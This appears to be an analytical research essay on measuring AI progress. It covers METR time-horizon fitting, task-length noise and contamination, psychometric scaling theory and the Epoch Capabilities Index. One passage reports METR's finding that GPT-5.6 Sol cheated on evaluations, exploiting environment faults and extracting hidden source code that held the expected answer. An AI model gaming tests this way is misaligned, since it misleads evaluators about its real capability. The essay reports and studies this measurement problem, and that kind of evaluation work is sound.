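The logistic curve predicts almost perfect results on very short tasks. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, it predicts a 99.99 percent chance of success on a one-second task. Real models occasionally fail such tasks, and these failures strongly affect the fit. One failure on a one-second task lowers the logarithm of the likelihood by 9.2, about as much as 13 failures on 12-hour tasks. The fit can reduce this penalty by making the curve shallower, which moves a strong model's 50 percent point to longer tasks.

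In a demonstration, METR changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success. This made Opus 4.6's results better on some tasks and worse on none, yet its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

If a test suite had only two task lengths, one minute and eight hours, METR's curve would pass exactly through both pass rates.

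| Pass rate, 1-minute tasks | Pass rate, 8-hour tasks | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 40% | 4.5 hours | 37 minutes |
| 99.9% | 40% | 5.7 hours | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| 98% | 55% | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 55% | 9.6 hours | 2 hours 41 minutes |

A model that passes 40 percent of the eight-hour tasks has its horizon between the short tasks and the eight-hour ones, and doing better on the short tasks raises it. If the model passes 55 percent of the eight-hour tasks, its horizon is beyond the longest task and has to be found by extending the curve. Doing better on the short tasks then lowers the horizon, because it makes the curve steeper and a steeper curve reaches 50 percent sooner. In METR's experiment, the horizon dropped substantially only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the end of the suite.

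The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit high and low pass rates separately. METR warns that a model's 80 percent horizon can therefore fall when the model does better on tasks it passes about 20 percent of the time. This means a newer model can have a lower 80 percent horizon than an older one without being worse at anything.

### Other curves for the same results

METR tried several ways to make the fit less sensitive to slips on easy tasks. One was a reliability ceiling, which multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995. METR based this figure roughly on research into how often people fail trivial tasks. In the example above, the ceiling reduces the penalty for failing a one-second task from 9.2 to 5.3. A further version also accounts for how repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

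The Cauchy curve approaches 0 and 100 percent much more slowly than the logistic curve. If the two are equally steep at 50 percent, the Cauchy curve is only at 94 percent where the logistic curve reaches 99.9 percent. METR also tried a Weibull survival curve, which treats a failure like a death. It resembles Ord's constant-risk curve, but the risk can rise or fall as the task goes on. Other fits kept the logistic or Cauchy curve but minimised squared errors, which limits how much any one surprising failure can affect the fit.

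The non-parametric methods assume no particular formula. The simplest averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. These methods follow the data closely, but they can't estimate success rates at lengths the suite doesn't contain.

For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50 percent horizon and 2 for the 80 percent horizon. Most of the methods lowered the 50 percent horizon and raised the 80 percent horizon. Other models' horizons, which are further from the end of the suite, generally moved less.

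To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each model's curve to the rest, and predicted the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian later found that the shared slope also beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. There seem to be too few tasks to estimate a separate slope for each model without adding more noise than information.

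That is a good reason to prefer a shared slope. But with a shared slope, the 80 percent horizon is always about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, so it can no longer show whether models are becoming more reliable. The test also can't show which curve is right beyond 30 hours, because the held-out task families contain no tasks that long either.

### Removing the public tasks

About 15 percent of the suite is public, so models may have seen some tasks in training. METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most 50 percent horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10 percent, some up and some down, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

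Almost all of this drop came from RE-Bench, the collection of machine-learning research problems. All five of its tasks in the current suite are public. On four of them, Opus 4.6 had success rates of 86 to 100 percent, compared with 0 to 50 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

Leaked answers probably don't explain this result. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. The RE-Bench tasks require code that runs faster or performs better, and Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at such work in general. METR suspects the result shows how much a few tasks can affect a time horizon. A drop of 40 percent is about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

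METR's confidence intervals are meant to capture this dependence on the tasks. METR randomly draws task families from the suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. The interval shows how far the horizon moves as the mix of tasks changes, which is often a factor of two in each direction. For Opus 4.6, the upper end is more than five times the estimate. METR therefore considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and the numbers support that. But the draws only reuse tasks already in the suite, so the interval doesn't account for kinds of work that METR never included.

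Every model attempts the same tasks, so an unusually easy set tends to raise all their horizons together. METR notes that this makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. METR still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the last one.

### Errors in the task lengths

The intervals also treat the human time for each task as exact. METR estimated the errors in these times by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with times that people later recorded. About 80 percent of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80 percent of the estimates were within a factor of four. The estimates matter most for strong models, because the lengths of 26 of the 31 longest tasks are estimates.

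Errors of this size bias time horizons. The tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately those whose times are too high, just as the top scorers in an exam are partly those who got lucky. A model that passes a "20-hour" task may therefore have done only ten hours' worth of work. This tends to inflate 50 percent horizons near the end of the suite, while the same noise lowers 80 percent horizons for models in general.

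Capping every task length at eight hours is a crude check on whether the long horizons come from a few tasks whose lengths were wildly overestimated. The cap lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent, but some stayed above eight hours, so those tasks can't be the whole explanation.

METR's other method, simulation and extrapolation (SIMEX), adds more noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extends that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. METR created 200 noisy versions of the data at each level of added noise. Under the fitted trend for Opus 4.6, adding as much noise as the data already contain would raise the horizon by about 56 percent. Removing the existing noise should then divide the horizon by 1.56, a reduction of 36 percent.

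Here are the results for Opus 4.6 with four of the curves. The uncorrected values are approximate because most were calculated from METR's percentage changes.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise removed | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 7.2 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Logistic with 0.995 ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 7.0 hours | 5.2 hours |
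| Logistic with shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.8 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 7.5 hours | 5.2 hours |

The correction brings the curves closer together, largely because it hardly changes the shared-slope estimate, which was already low. This also favours the shared slope. Even the lowest value in the table is just inside METR's interval for the model, which starts at 5 hours.

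The 7.6-hour figure is uncertain, though, because METR has no data with less noise than the real data and had to extrapolate. When METR's simulations added as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the horizon rose by anywhere from 0 to 150 percent. METR therefore can't rule out that the horizon without noise is anywhere from 0 to 60 percent lower than the measured one.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent after accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR ignores. This increase could offset much of METR's noise correction. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14 percent, and a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3.

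The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of this analysis. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times understate the length of the harder tasks more than that of the easier ones, and growth has been faster than the chart shows.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

By May 2026, the best models had reached the limit of what the task suite could measure. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Forecasters should therefore treat this result as a lower limit, because plotting it at exactly 16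 hours would make progress look slower if the true value is higher.

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find such runs, and human reviewers then decide how to score them. Sol's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how these runs were scored.

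| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The gap between the first and last rows is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of four months. No choice of curve changes the time horizon nearly as much. Counting the attempts as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

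METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It based its judgement that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess one model's risks, but because the judgement relies on the trend, it can't be used as evidence that the trend has continued.

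## Whether equal steps on an ability scale mean equal gains

Suppose METR could measure time horizons without any of these errors, and found that the longest horizon rose from one hour to two in one year and from two hours to four in the next. Progress was steady if every doubling is an equal gain in capability, but twice as fast in the second year if every extra hour is an equal gain. Better measurements would not show which is right, because that depends on what kind of scale a time horizon is.

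Temperature can be measured on each of the three main kinds of scale. An ordinal scale, such as cold, warm and hot, gives only an order. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences also stand for equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true zero, in this case absolute zero, so 300 kelvins is twice 150. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because in kelvins these are 293 and 283, less than 4 percent apart.

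| Scale | Example | Changes that leave it equally valid | Claim about AI that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Cold, warm, hot | Any that keep the order | "This model is better than that one" |
| Interval | Celsius | y = mx + c, with m above 0 | "Progress was faster than last year" |
| Ratio | Kelvin | y = mx, with m above 0 | "This model is twice as capable" |

Some claims about pace hold even if equal steps on the scale don't mean equal gains. If an open-weight model matches the best model of nine months ago, it is nine months behind on any scale that ranks models in the same order. A sudden change of pace also remains visible after most rescaling, because a smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged. A gradual acceleration over several years can disappear under the same kind of rescaling.

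### The argument that the spacing is a convention

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no current measure of AI capability is an interval scale. Applied to item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index, the argument has four steps:

1. Test results establish, at least roughly, which models are better than which.
2. The gaps between models on the scale come from the link function.
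3. Other link functions can fit the results about as well.
4. The gaps are therefore a convention, and so is any claim about pace that depends on them.

The choice of curve affects the relative size of the gaps between models. If three models score 27, 50 and 88 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a logistic curve puts them at −1, 0 and +2 relative to the benchmark's difficulty, so the upper gap is twice the lower one. The ratio is 1.9 with a bell curve and 1.7 with a straight line.

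These differences are modest, and Lewis accepts that swapping one ordinary curve for another would leave the index's broad trend much the same. With enough data, results can also favour one curve over another. Lewis notes that chess ratings moved from the bell curve to the logistic because weaker players won more often than the bell curve predicted. If step 3 were only about ordinary curves, it would cast doubt on small differences in pace and little else.

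In item response theory, an analyst can replace ability with any increasing function of it, rewrite the item curves to match, and get exactly the same fit. Bond and Lang (2013) explain this in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*. In *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*, Lord (1975) studied six sets of test data in which harder items tended to have steeper slopes, and removed this pattern by transforming the ability scale.

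The Rasch model, P(pass) = σ(θ − b), shows how. If we define a model's strength as s = e^θ and an item's resistance as d = e^b, the same formula becomes

P(pass) = s/(s + d)

Both versions predict the same chance of success for every model on every item, so no test result could favour either. But abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become strengths of 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so steady progress in ability is rapidly accelerating progress in strength. METR's formula contains the same choice, since it fits equally well whether we call log₂ h or h the model's ability.

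This version of step 3 is certainly true, but it is also true of temperature. Physicists could replace Celsius with an exponential of Celsius and rewrite every law of heat to match. One good reason they don't is that steps that are equal on one kind of thermometer are roughly equal on another, since mercury and alcohol expand almost in proportion to each other. Lewis argues that measures of AI capability lack this consistency, because the index rises roughly linearly while time horizons rise exponentially. The useful question is therefore whether any scale gives the same simple rule for many different items.

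### Can test results fix the spacing?

The psychologist Joel Michell has long objected, in Lewis's summary, that psychometricians assume in their models that a trait is a quantity. On this view, whether ability comes in equal units is an empirical question, and fitting a model that assumes equal units does not answer it.

Followers of Rasch reply with additive conjoint measurement, a theory that derives intervals from order alone. In 1979, Perline, Wright and Wainer presented the Rasch model as a special case of this theory in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*. The theory applies when two factors jointly produce an outcome, as ability and difficulty produce a chance of passing. It tests whether the gaps within each factor add up consistently. The invented table below fails this test.

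| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 65% | 45% |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| Model C | 50% | 20% | 10% |

A does better on item 2 than B does on item 1, so A's lead over B must be larger than the gap in difficulty between items 1 and 2. B does better on item 3 than C does on item 2, so B's lead over C must be larger than the gap between items 2 and 3. Together, these inequalities imply that A's lead over C is larger than the gap between items 1 and 3, so A should do better on item 3 than C does on item 1. But A scores 45 percent on item 3, while C scores 50 percent on item 1. No set of abilities and difficulties can produce this table, whatever link function the items share.

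If a large table passes this check and a few related ones, the data determine the gaps, apart from the choice of zero and unit. This answers the first step of Lewis's argument well, because pass rates on individual items contain much more information than the order of the models. But real pass rates are noisy, and the original theory made no allowance for chance. Perline and colleagues saw it as an advantage of the Rasch model that it is probabilistic from the start. They analysed two data sets with both methods, and one application was predicting parole outcomes.

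Even a table that passes every check fits differences between abilities and ratios of strengths equally well, so s/(s + d) can still be used. The Rasch model does give "equal steps" a clear meaning. Each unit of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of passing any item, however hard the item is.

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not have this property, because its benchmarks differ in slope, so the same gain adds more to the log-odds on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML. A model at 140 should score higher on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, but a model at 150 should score higher on ARC-AGI. Neither benchmark is harder for every model, which violates the simplest condition of conjoint measurement. Within each benchmark, equal steps on the index still add equal amounts to the log-odds, but only if every benchmark follows the same logistic shape. Lewis doubts this in principle and observes that some benchmarks'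 curves are only roughly S-shaped.

If an analyst kept only items with equal slopes, the good fit would partly reflect that selection, as Lewis points out, and the scale would need other evidence to support it.

Michell raises a problem with perfectly discriminating items, which every model above the item's difficulty always passes and every model below it always fails. If all items were like this, a model that passes the ten easiest would be better than one that passes nine, but the results would not show by how much. The spacing in a Rasch scale comes entirely from chance variation in whether models pass items, so it disappears just when measurement seems to become perfect. Lewis suggests a partial answer, that an item with a gradual curve is more informative, provided that the randomness reflects ability rather than noise.

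METR's repeated attempts suggest that AI models usually either can or can't do a particular task. The spacing of an index built from overall scores therefore depends partly on the spread of task difficulty that test writers happened to choose.

### From answering questions to doing the job

Lewis also makes an argument that would apply even to a flawless Rasch scale. Such a scale measures how well a model answers a certain kind of question, while forecasters usually care about something else, such as how well the model could do research or break into a network. A loose connection between the two is enough to put models in the right order, because a model that answers more mathematics questions correctly is probably better at mathematics. But equal steps on the scale match equal gains in the ability forecasters care about only if the connection is almost as exact as a physical law.

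Equal steps on an ability scale sometimes mean equal gains. Someone who takes twice as long to run 100 metres is about half as fast. But running speed is only one part of being a good footballer, so a player who runs 10 percent faster is not 10 percent better at football.

The value of a given gain in AI ability depends on the job, so no single spacing of the ability scale could make equal steps equally valuable for every job. For example, going from 0.1 to 5 percent success and going from 95 to 99.9 percent are both gains of 3.96 in log-odds. For an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, the first gain raises the chance of at least one success from about 10 to 99 percent, while the second has almost no value. For software that flies an aircraft, the first gain is useless, but the second cuts failures from one in 20 to one in 1,000.

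This argument seems harder to answer than the one about link functions. More data and better-designed items could improve the intervals on a test but can't determine what a gain on the test is worth elsewhere.

### What rescaling did to school test results

The best evidence that spacing matters in practice comes from schools. Bond and Lang examined the gap between the average reading scores of Black and white pupils in the United States from kindergarten to third grade. Earlier research had found a modest gap at the start of school that widened quickly. Researchers express the gap in standard deviations of that grade's scores, so its size depends on how the scale spaces the scores.

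The study used two large surveys of American children, which tested reading with the PIAT and the ECLS-K assessment. Bond and Lang searched for the order-preserving transformations that made the gap grow most and least. They also looked for transformations that maximized the correlation between an early test and a later one. The table shows the change in the gap from kindergarten to third grade, in standard deviations.

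| Scale | PIAT | ECLS-K |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.36 | +0.35 |
| Least growth | −0.18 | +0.05 |
| Most growth | +0.58 | +0.64 |
| Chosen for prediction | −0.05 | +0.26 |

On the PIAT, the choice of scale alone determined whether the gap more than doubled or shrank. Pupils' answers and their rank order on each test stayed the same. Some of the extreme scales are implausible because they treat pupils across wide bands of scores as almost identical. But the scales chosen for prediction were less extreme, and one of them still reversed the result.

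In the ECLS-K data, part of the original growth in the gap came from changes in spacing between grades. The gap would have grown by 0.09 standard deviations even if every pupil had kept the same rank from kindergarten entry onwards. Bond and Lang quote the psychologist Thorndike, who warned in 1966 that unequal intervals usually do little harm in rough studies of relationships but matter much more for changes in scores. His warning applies to trends in AI ability, which are series of changes in scores.

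The same problem affects value-added ratings, which judge teachers by how much their pupils' scores rise. Suppose one class goes from 20 to 30 percent and another from 80 to 88. The first class gained more in percentage points (10 against 8) but less in log-odds (0.54 against 0.61), so changing the scale reverses the teachers' ranking. Bond and Lang cite a similar example that Lang gave in 2010. Dale Ballou found in 2009 that estimates of teachers' effects changed when he used methods that relied only on the order of pupils' scores.

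Scales that join several school grades are the closest parallel to the Epoch Capabilities Index, because they link easy tests to harder ones through shared questions or pupils. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for the field, describes scaling as developing a transformation that assigns numbers or ordered indicators to test performance. Depending on the transformation, the same learning can appear to slow down or speed up. If the median pupils in five successive grades have abilities of 0, 1.0, 1.8, 2.4 and 2.8, their yearly gains shrink from 1.0 to 0.4. If each ability θ is instead expressed as a strength, e^θ, the yearly gains grow from 1.7 to 5.4.

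Lewis reports that real methods for putting different school grades on one scale also disagree, with some making progress look compressed and others explosive, and little evidence to decide between them. These methods can draw on hundreds of test items and thousands of pupils, far more data than Epoch AI has for its index.

### Epoch AI's reading of its index

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. It considers the absolute slope of the trend meaningless but interprets changes in the slope as progress speeding up or slowing down. It says other things people care about need not be linear in index points. For example, when the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

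That last qualification means accepting most of Lewis's second argument. Going from 100 to 110 and going from 140 to 150 would each multiply the horizon by four, but the second gain would add far more hours. Whether the two gains are equal therefore depends on whether they are measured in index points or in hours.

Equal steps on an ability scale may not seem equally impressive. In Ho and colleagues' original fit, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people were less impressed by it. As Lewis recounts, the researchers suggested that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change feel gradual, or that sparse early data had made the older estimates unreliable. Lewis gives a simpler explanation, that the gaps came from modelling assumptions and so there was little reason to expect them to match people's impressions.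 It is unclear from the evidence which explanation is right, and public impressions are a poor standard for judging a scale anyway.

The intervals are not completely arbitrary, however. Lewis concedes that capability must be closer to linear in the index than in the index raised to the power of 250. People can also roughly compare some intervals, just as they can tell that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Forecasters can therefore reject absurd scales, but they still can't treat a modest change in the index's slope as a measured change in the pace of progress, especially if the mix of benchmarks changed at about the same time.

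### Time and money as anchors

Hours have a true zero, so a time horizon is a ratio scale of task length. A four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one. Forecasters run into problems when they also treat it as a ratio scale of capability.

METR estimates the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. Lewis points out that if capability is proportional to the horizon, this one update added more capability (426 minutes) than all earlier progress in AI combined. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and on the 80 percent horizon the update added only about 40 percent as much as all earlier progress. But the oddity doesn't depend on these two models, because under any steady exponential trend the latest doubling adds about as many hours as all the earlier ones combined.

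A defender could accept this conclusion because it is true of task length, but it is much harder to believe of capability in general. Taking the logarithm of the horizon removes the oddity by making every doubling an equal step, but "twice as capable" then has no fixed meaning, because the zero of the logarithm depends on whether we measure the horizon in minutes or hours.

Two arguments make the logarithm the more natural choice, though they don't prove that equal ratios of time are equal gains in capability. Large projects often break into several smaller ones, which break into smaller ones again, so each extra level of complexity multiplies the time. Lewis adds that studies of human test-takers usually model differences in ability as multiplying completion times. METR's engineers, for instance, were about ten times as fast as the outside participants on tasks from maintaining METR's code.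 Timing faster people would therefore leave the gaps between the logarithms of the horizons unchanged.

Calendar time is another possible anchor. Forecasters can say how many months of frontier progress separate two models, which requires only that models can be ranked by ability. But the frontier always advances by one month per month on this scale, so the scale can never show that progress has sped up.

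Money measures something people plainly care about. Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI progress. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends usage data, estimates of economic impact and willingness to pay, but warns that these measures lag and are harder to obtain. The price of a better model shows what the improvement is worth to buyers, and nobody has to say how much capability was added.

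Prices also distort differences in ability. The best footballers earn many times as much as typical professionals, although they do not run or kick many times better, because the winners collect most of the rewards. Similarly, a slightly better AI model could win most of a market. Economic effects can also lag far behind ability. Lewis notes that time horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's estimates of AI's effect on software engineers' productivity went from a 20 percent loss to perhaps a 20 percent gain. Dangerous capabilities may have no market price. Lewis suggests security incidents and insurance premiums as indicators of cyber risk, but both may rise only after the harm that a threshold is meant to prevent.

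Bond and Lang's follow-up study, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, anchored test scores by replacing each one with the average amount of schooling eventually completed by pupils who got that score in that grade. The gap still grew rapidly in the early years, but once they corrected for measurement error, it was large from the start and roughly constant. Anchoring gave the scale a meaningful unit, but the trend depended on getting the correction right. Anchoring also required outcomes from many years later, which nobody has for a new AI model.

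### Is it enough for a scale to predict well?

A forecaster may not need equal steps to mean equal gains. Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends only on order, so if a trend line reaches the threshold in March, stretching the scale moves the line and the threshold together and leaves the date unchanged. The scale matters only because forecasters tend to draw straight lines, and a line that is straight on one scale can be curved on another. On this view, the best scale is the one on which straight lines have given the most accurate forecasts, whatever its units mean.

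This standard is sensible and avoids most of Lewis's objections, but it may not tell us much about the trend, because two scales can predict almost equally well and still show different trends. In Bond and Lang's PIAT results, rescaling to improve prediction raised the correlation between the early vocabulary test and the kindergarten reading test only from 0.32 to 0.35, yet the gap went from growing by 0.36 standard deviations to shrinking slightly.

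The rescaling also used kindergarten scores, but about 18 percent of the third-graders scored above the highest kindergarten score. The data used to choose the scale therefore gave no direct evidence about how to space those pupils' scores. Forecasters face the same problem when they choose a scale using past models and extend it to stronger ones. To justify that choice, they need a good fit to existing scores and a record of the scale predicting how later, stronger models perform, over gaps as long as the one they now want to forecast across.

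## Whether straight trends come from the transform

A forecaster can make any steadily rising series straight by choosing the right scale. Suppose the best score on a suite is 10 percent one year, then 15, 35 and 80 percent in the next three. If a new scale assigns those scores the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, progress is exactly one unit a year. The scale is a monotone transform because it keeps the scores in order, but the straight line is no evidence about AI, since the forecaster chose the scale to produce it. More generally, if scores follow a rising curve y = f(t), applying the inverse f⁻¹ turns each score back into its date, which increases linearly with time.

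A straight trend is therefore a finding only if the forecaster chose the transform for some reason other than making the trend straight. A good linear fit isn't enough, because many curves look fairly straight. For example, if progress starts from zero speed and accelerates constantly (y = t²), a straight line still explains 94 percent of the variation in scores taken at evenly spaced times.

### Did anyone look at the trend first?

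The Epoch Capabilities Index does well on this test. Ho and colleagues estimated abilities without using release dates or training compute, so their calculation could not adjust the scale to make progress over time look straight. They did choose the S-curve, but it probably isn't what makes the trend straight. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent fitted the scores about as well, with typical errors of about ten points for both curves. The S-curve did slightly better on AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalise a fit for its errors and for each parameter.

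The two curves differ mostly near 0 and 100 percent. Linked benchmarks let the fit place many models using scores between those extremes, where the S-curve is nearly straight. From 20 to 80 percent, successive 15-point steps raise the log-odds by 0.77, 0.62, 0.62 and 0.77. However, the comparison tested only how well each curve fitted the scores, not whether the trend over time stayed straight.

The choice of benchmarks is a bigger concern, because people design benchmarks to tell current models apart. If progress were slowing but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores on the new benchmarks would still climb quickly. The fit can correct for this by giving the new benchmarks steeper slopes, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape.

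Time horizons pass part of the test. METR measured difficulty by timing people, which doesn't depend on when AI models came out. But the trend is straight only in the logarithm of the horizon, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) says it uses the logarithm to put progress on an approximately linear scale. The previous section gave independent reasons to compare times by their ratios, so the logarithm is a reasonable choice, but those who chose it knew how it would affect the shape of the trend.

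### Counting records gives an equally straight line

Across all models, index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks would look much like a chart of the index. A correlation this high is unsurprising, since values drawn from a bell curve correlate at 0.98 with their ranks.

Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. A straight line through their index values explains 98 percent of the variation. If we replace those values with the numbers 1 to 13, in order, a straight line still explains 98 percent.

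Counting records measures progress poorly because the count depends on how often developers release models. A company that split one large improvement into ten small releases would appear to progress ten times as fast. The index avoids this problem, since ten small gains should add up to one large one. But the index is better than a count only if it gets the sizes of the gaps between models right, and the straight line is almost no evidence that it does.

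### Time horizons from accuracy alone

The blog post *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's exponential trend follows almost automatically from its method. The post uses only each model's overall pass rate, the list of human task times and a fixed slope of 0.7, ignoring which tasks the model passed. It then finds the horizon at which METR's formula would predict that pass rate, and recovers the same exponential trend.

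A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that the logistic curve doesn't cause the exponential trend, since even a deliberately silly alternative to it gave exponential growth. The employee attributed the trend to task lengths spread roughly evenly in log time, raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate, and longer tasks being consistently harder for models.

Some of METR's results, as listed by Epoch AI, show how closely the two measures move together.

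| Model | Average score | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10% | 2 seconds |
| Qwen2-72B | 30% | 2.2 minutes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36% | 5.2 minutes |
| o1-preview | 49% | 22 minutes |
| o1 | 56% | 39 minutes |
| o3 | 65% | 91 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 67% | 110 minutes |

From Qwen2-72B to Grok 4, the raw score rises six or seven points with each doubling of the horizon. Tasks spread evenly across the 16 doublings between one second and 18 hours would produce this pattern, because each doubling would let a model complete another sixteenth of the tasks, adding 6.25 points. At that rate, a score that rises 19 points a year gives about three doublings a year.

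On this suite, "raw scores are rising steadily" and "horizons are growing exponentially" are nearly the same observation, so neither is independent evidence for the other. The progress from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 can be made to sound modest, as a gain of about nine points in raw score, or large, as a tripling of the horizon.

But the even spread of tasks in log time explains why the raw scores rise in a straight line, not why the horizons grow exponentially. Suppose a model passes every task shorter than its horizon and fails every longer one. Here are its scores on two suites whose tasks range from 1 to 16 hours.

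| Horizon | Tasks evenly spaced in log time | Tasks evenly spaced in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0% | 0% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 7% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 75% | 47% |
| 16 hours | 100% | 100% |

The raw scores rise steadily on one suite and accelerate on the other, but an analyst who knows the task lengths would recover the same horizons from both. One of METR's researchers similarly said in the discussion that a suite's task lengths need to span many orders of magnitude but don't need to be spread exactly evenly.

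The accuracy-only method also assumes that models fail the long tasks. Its horizons would stay exactly the same if the human times were shuffled among the tasks. METR's fit to individual tasks would find a slope near zero, a sign that the horizon was meaningless. The task-level results thus add little to the shape of the trend, but they are needed to show that task length matters.

The post also claims that almost any newly solved task would continue the trend. Another commenter objected that this depends on when a model solves it. If models had taken twice as long to make the same gains, the line would be half as steep. A third commenter estimated each horizon using only tasks of similar length, which assumes no overall curve, and found a similar trend with wider error bars. After that, the post's author accepted that the logistic curve probably doesn't matter.

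The post's argument about the number of tasks is stronger. In 2025 the frontier horizon was between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range, or seven per doubling. If a model solves tasks in order of length, each one moves its horizon by a seventh of a doubling, which is about two and a half weeks of progress at a doubling time of four months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed around 60 percent of the one- to two-hour tasks but none of the six two- to four-hour tasks, most of which were hacking challenges. The post suggests that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking. Descriptions of the tasks were public, so a developer could also raise its models' horizon by training on similar tasks, perhaps unintentionally.

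### The 2024 acceleration

Progress on both scales seems to have sped up in 2024. This is a good test case because a smooth change of scale can't create a sudden break, so the break must come from a change in either the models or the tests.

| Measure | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' ability scale | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 times |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 times |
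| METR time horizon | doubling in 7 months | doubling in 4 months | 1.75 times |

Ho and colleagues placed the break in April 2024 by fitting two straight lines that meet at whichever date works best. In their tests on artificial data with moderate noise, this method found a true doubling of pace within two to three months. But when the pace had not changed, it falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the period covered. If a forecaster thinks an acceleration is as likely as not, and the method never misses a real one, a detection would raise the probability only to about 72 percent. The speed-up in the real data fell just short of the twofold increase required to count as a detection.

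Epoch AI repeated the analysis on data from December 2021 to December 2025 and put the break at 8 April 2024. The 90 percent intervals are March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. A two-line fit scored better than a single line on both AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4), where lower is better. It also scored better in about 90 percent of resamples on AIC and 80 percent on BIC.

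This is moderately good evidence of a change in pace, but it rests on just 17 record-setting models, and the search covered 5,000 possible break dates. AIC and BIC count the date as a single extra parameter, which probably makes the two-line fit look better than it should. Epoch AI also didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, so the change may have been gradual.

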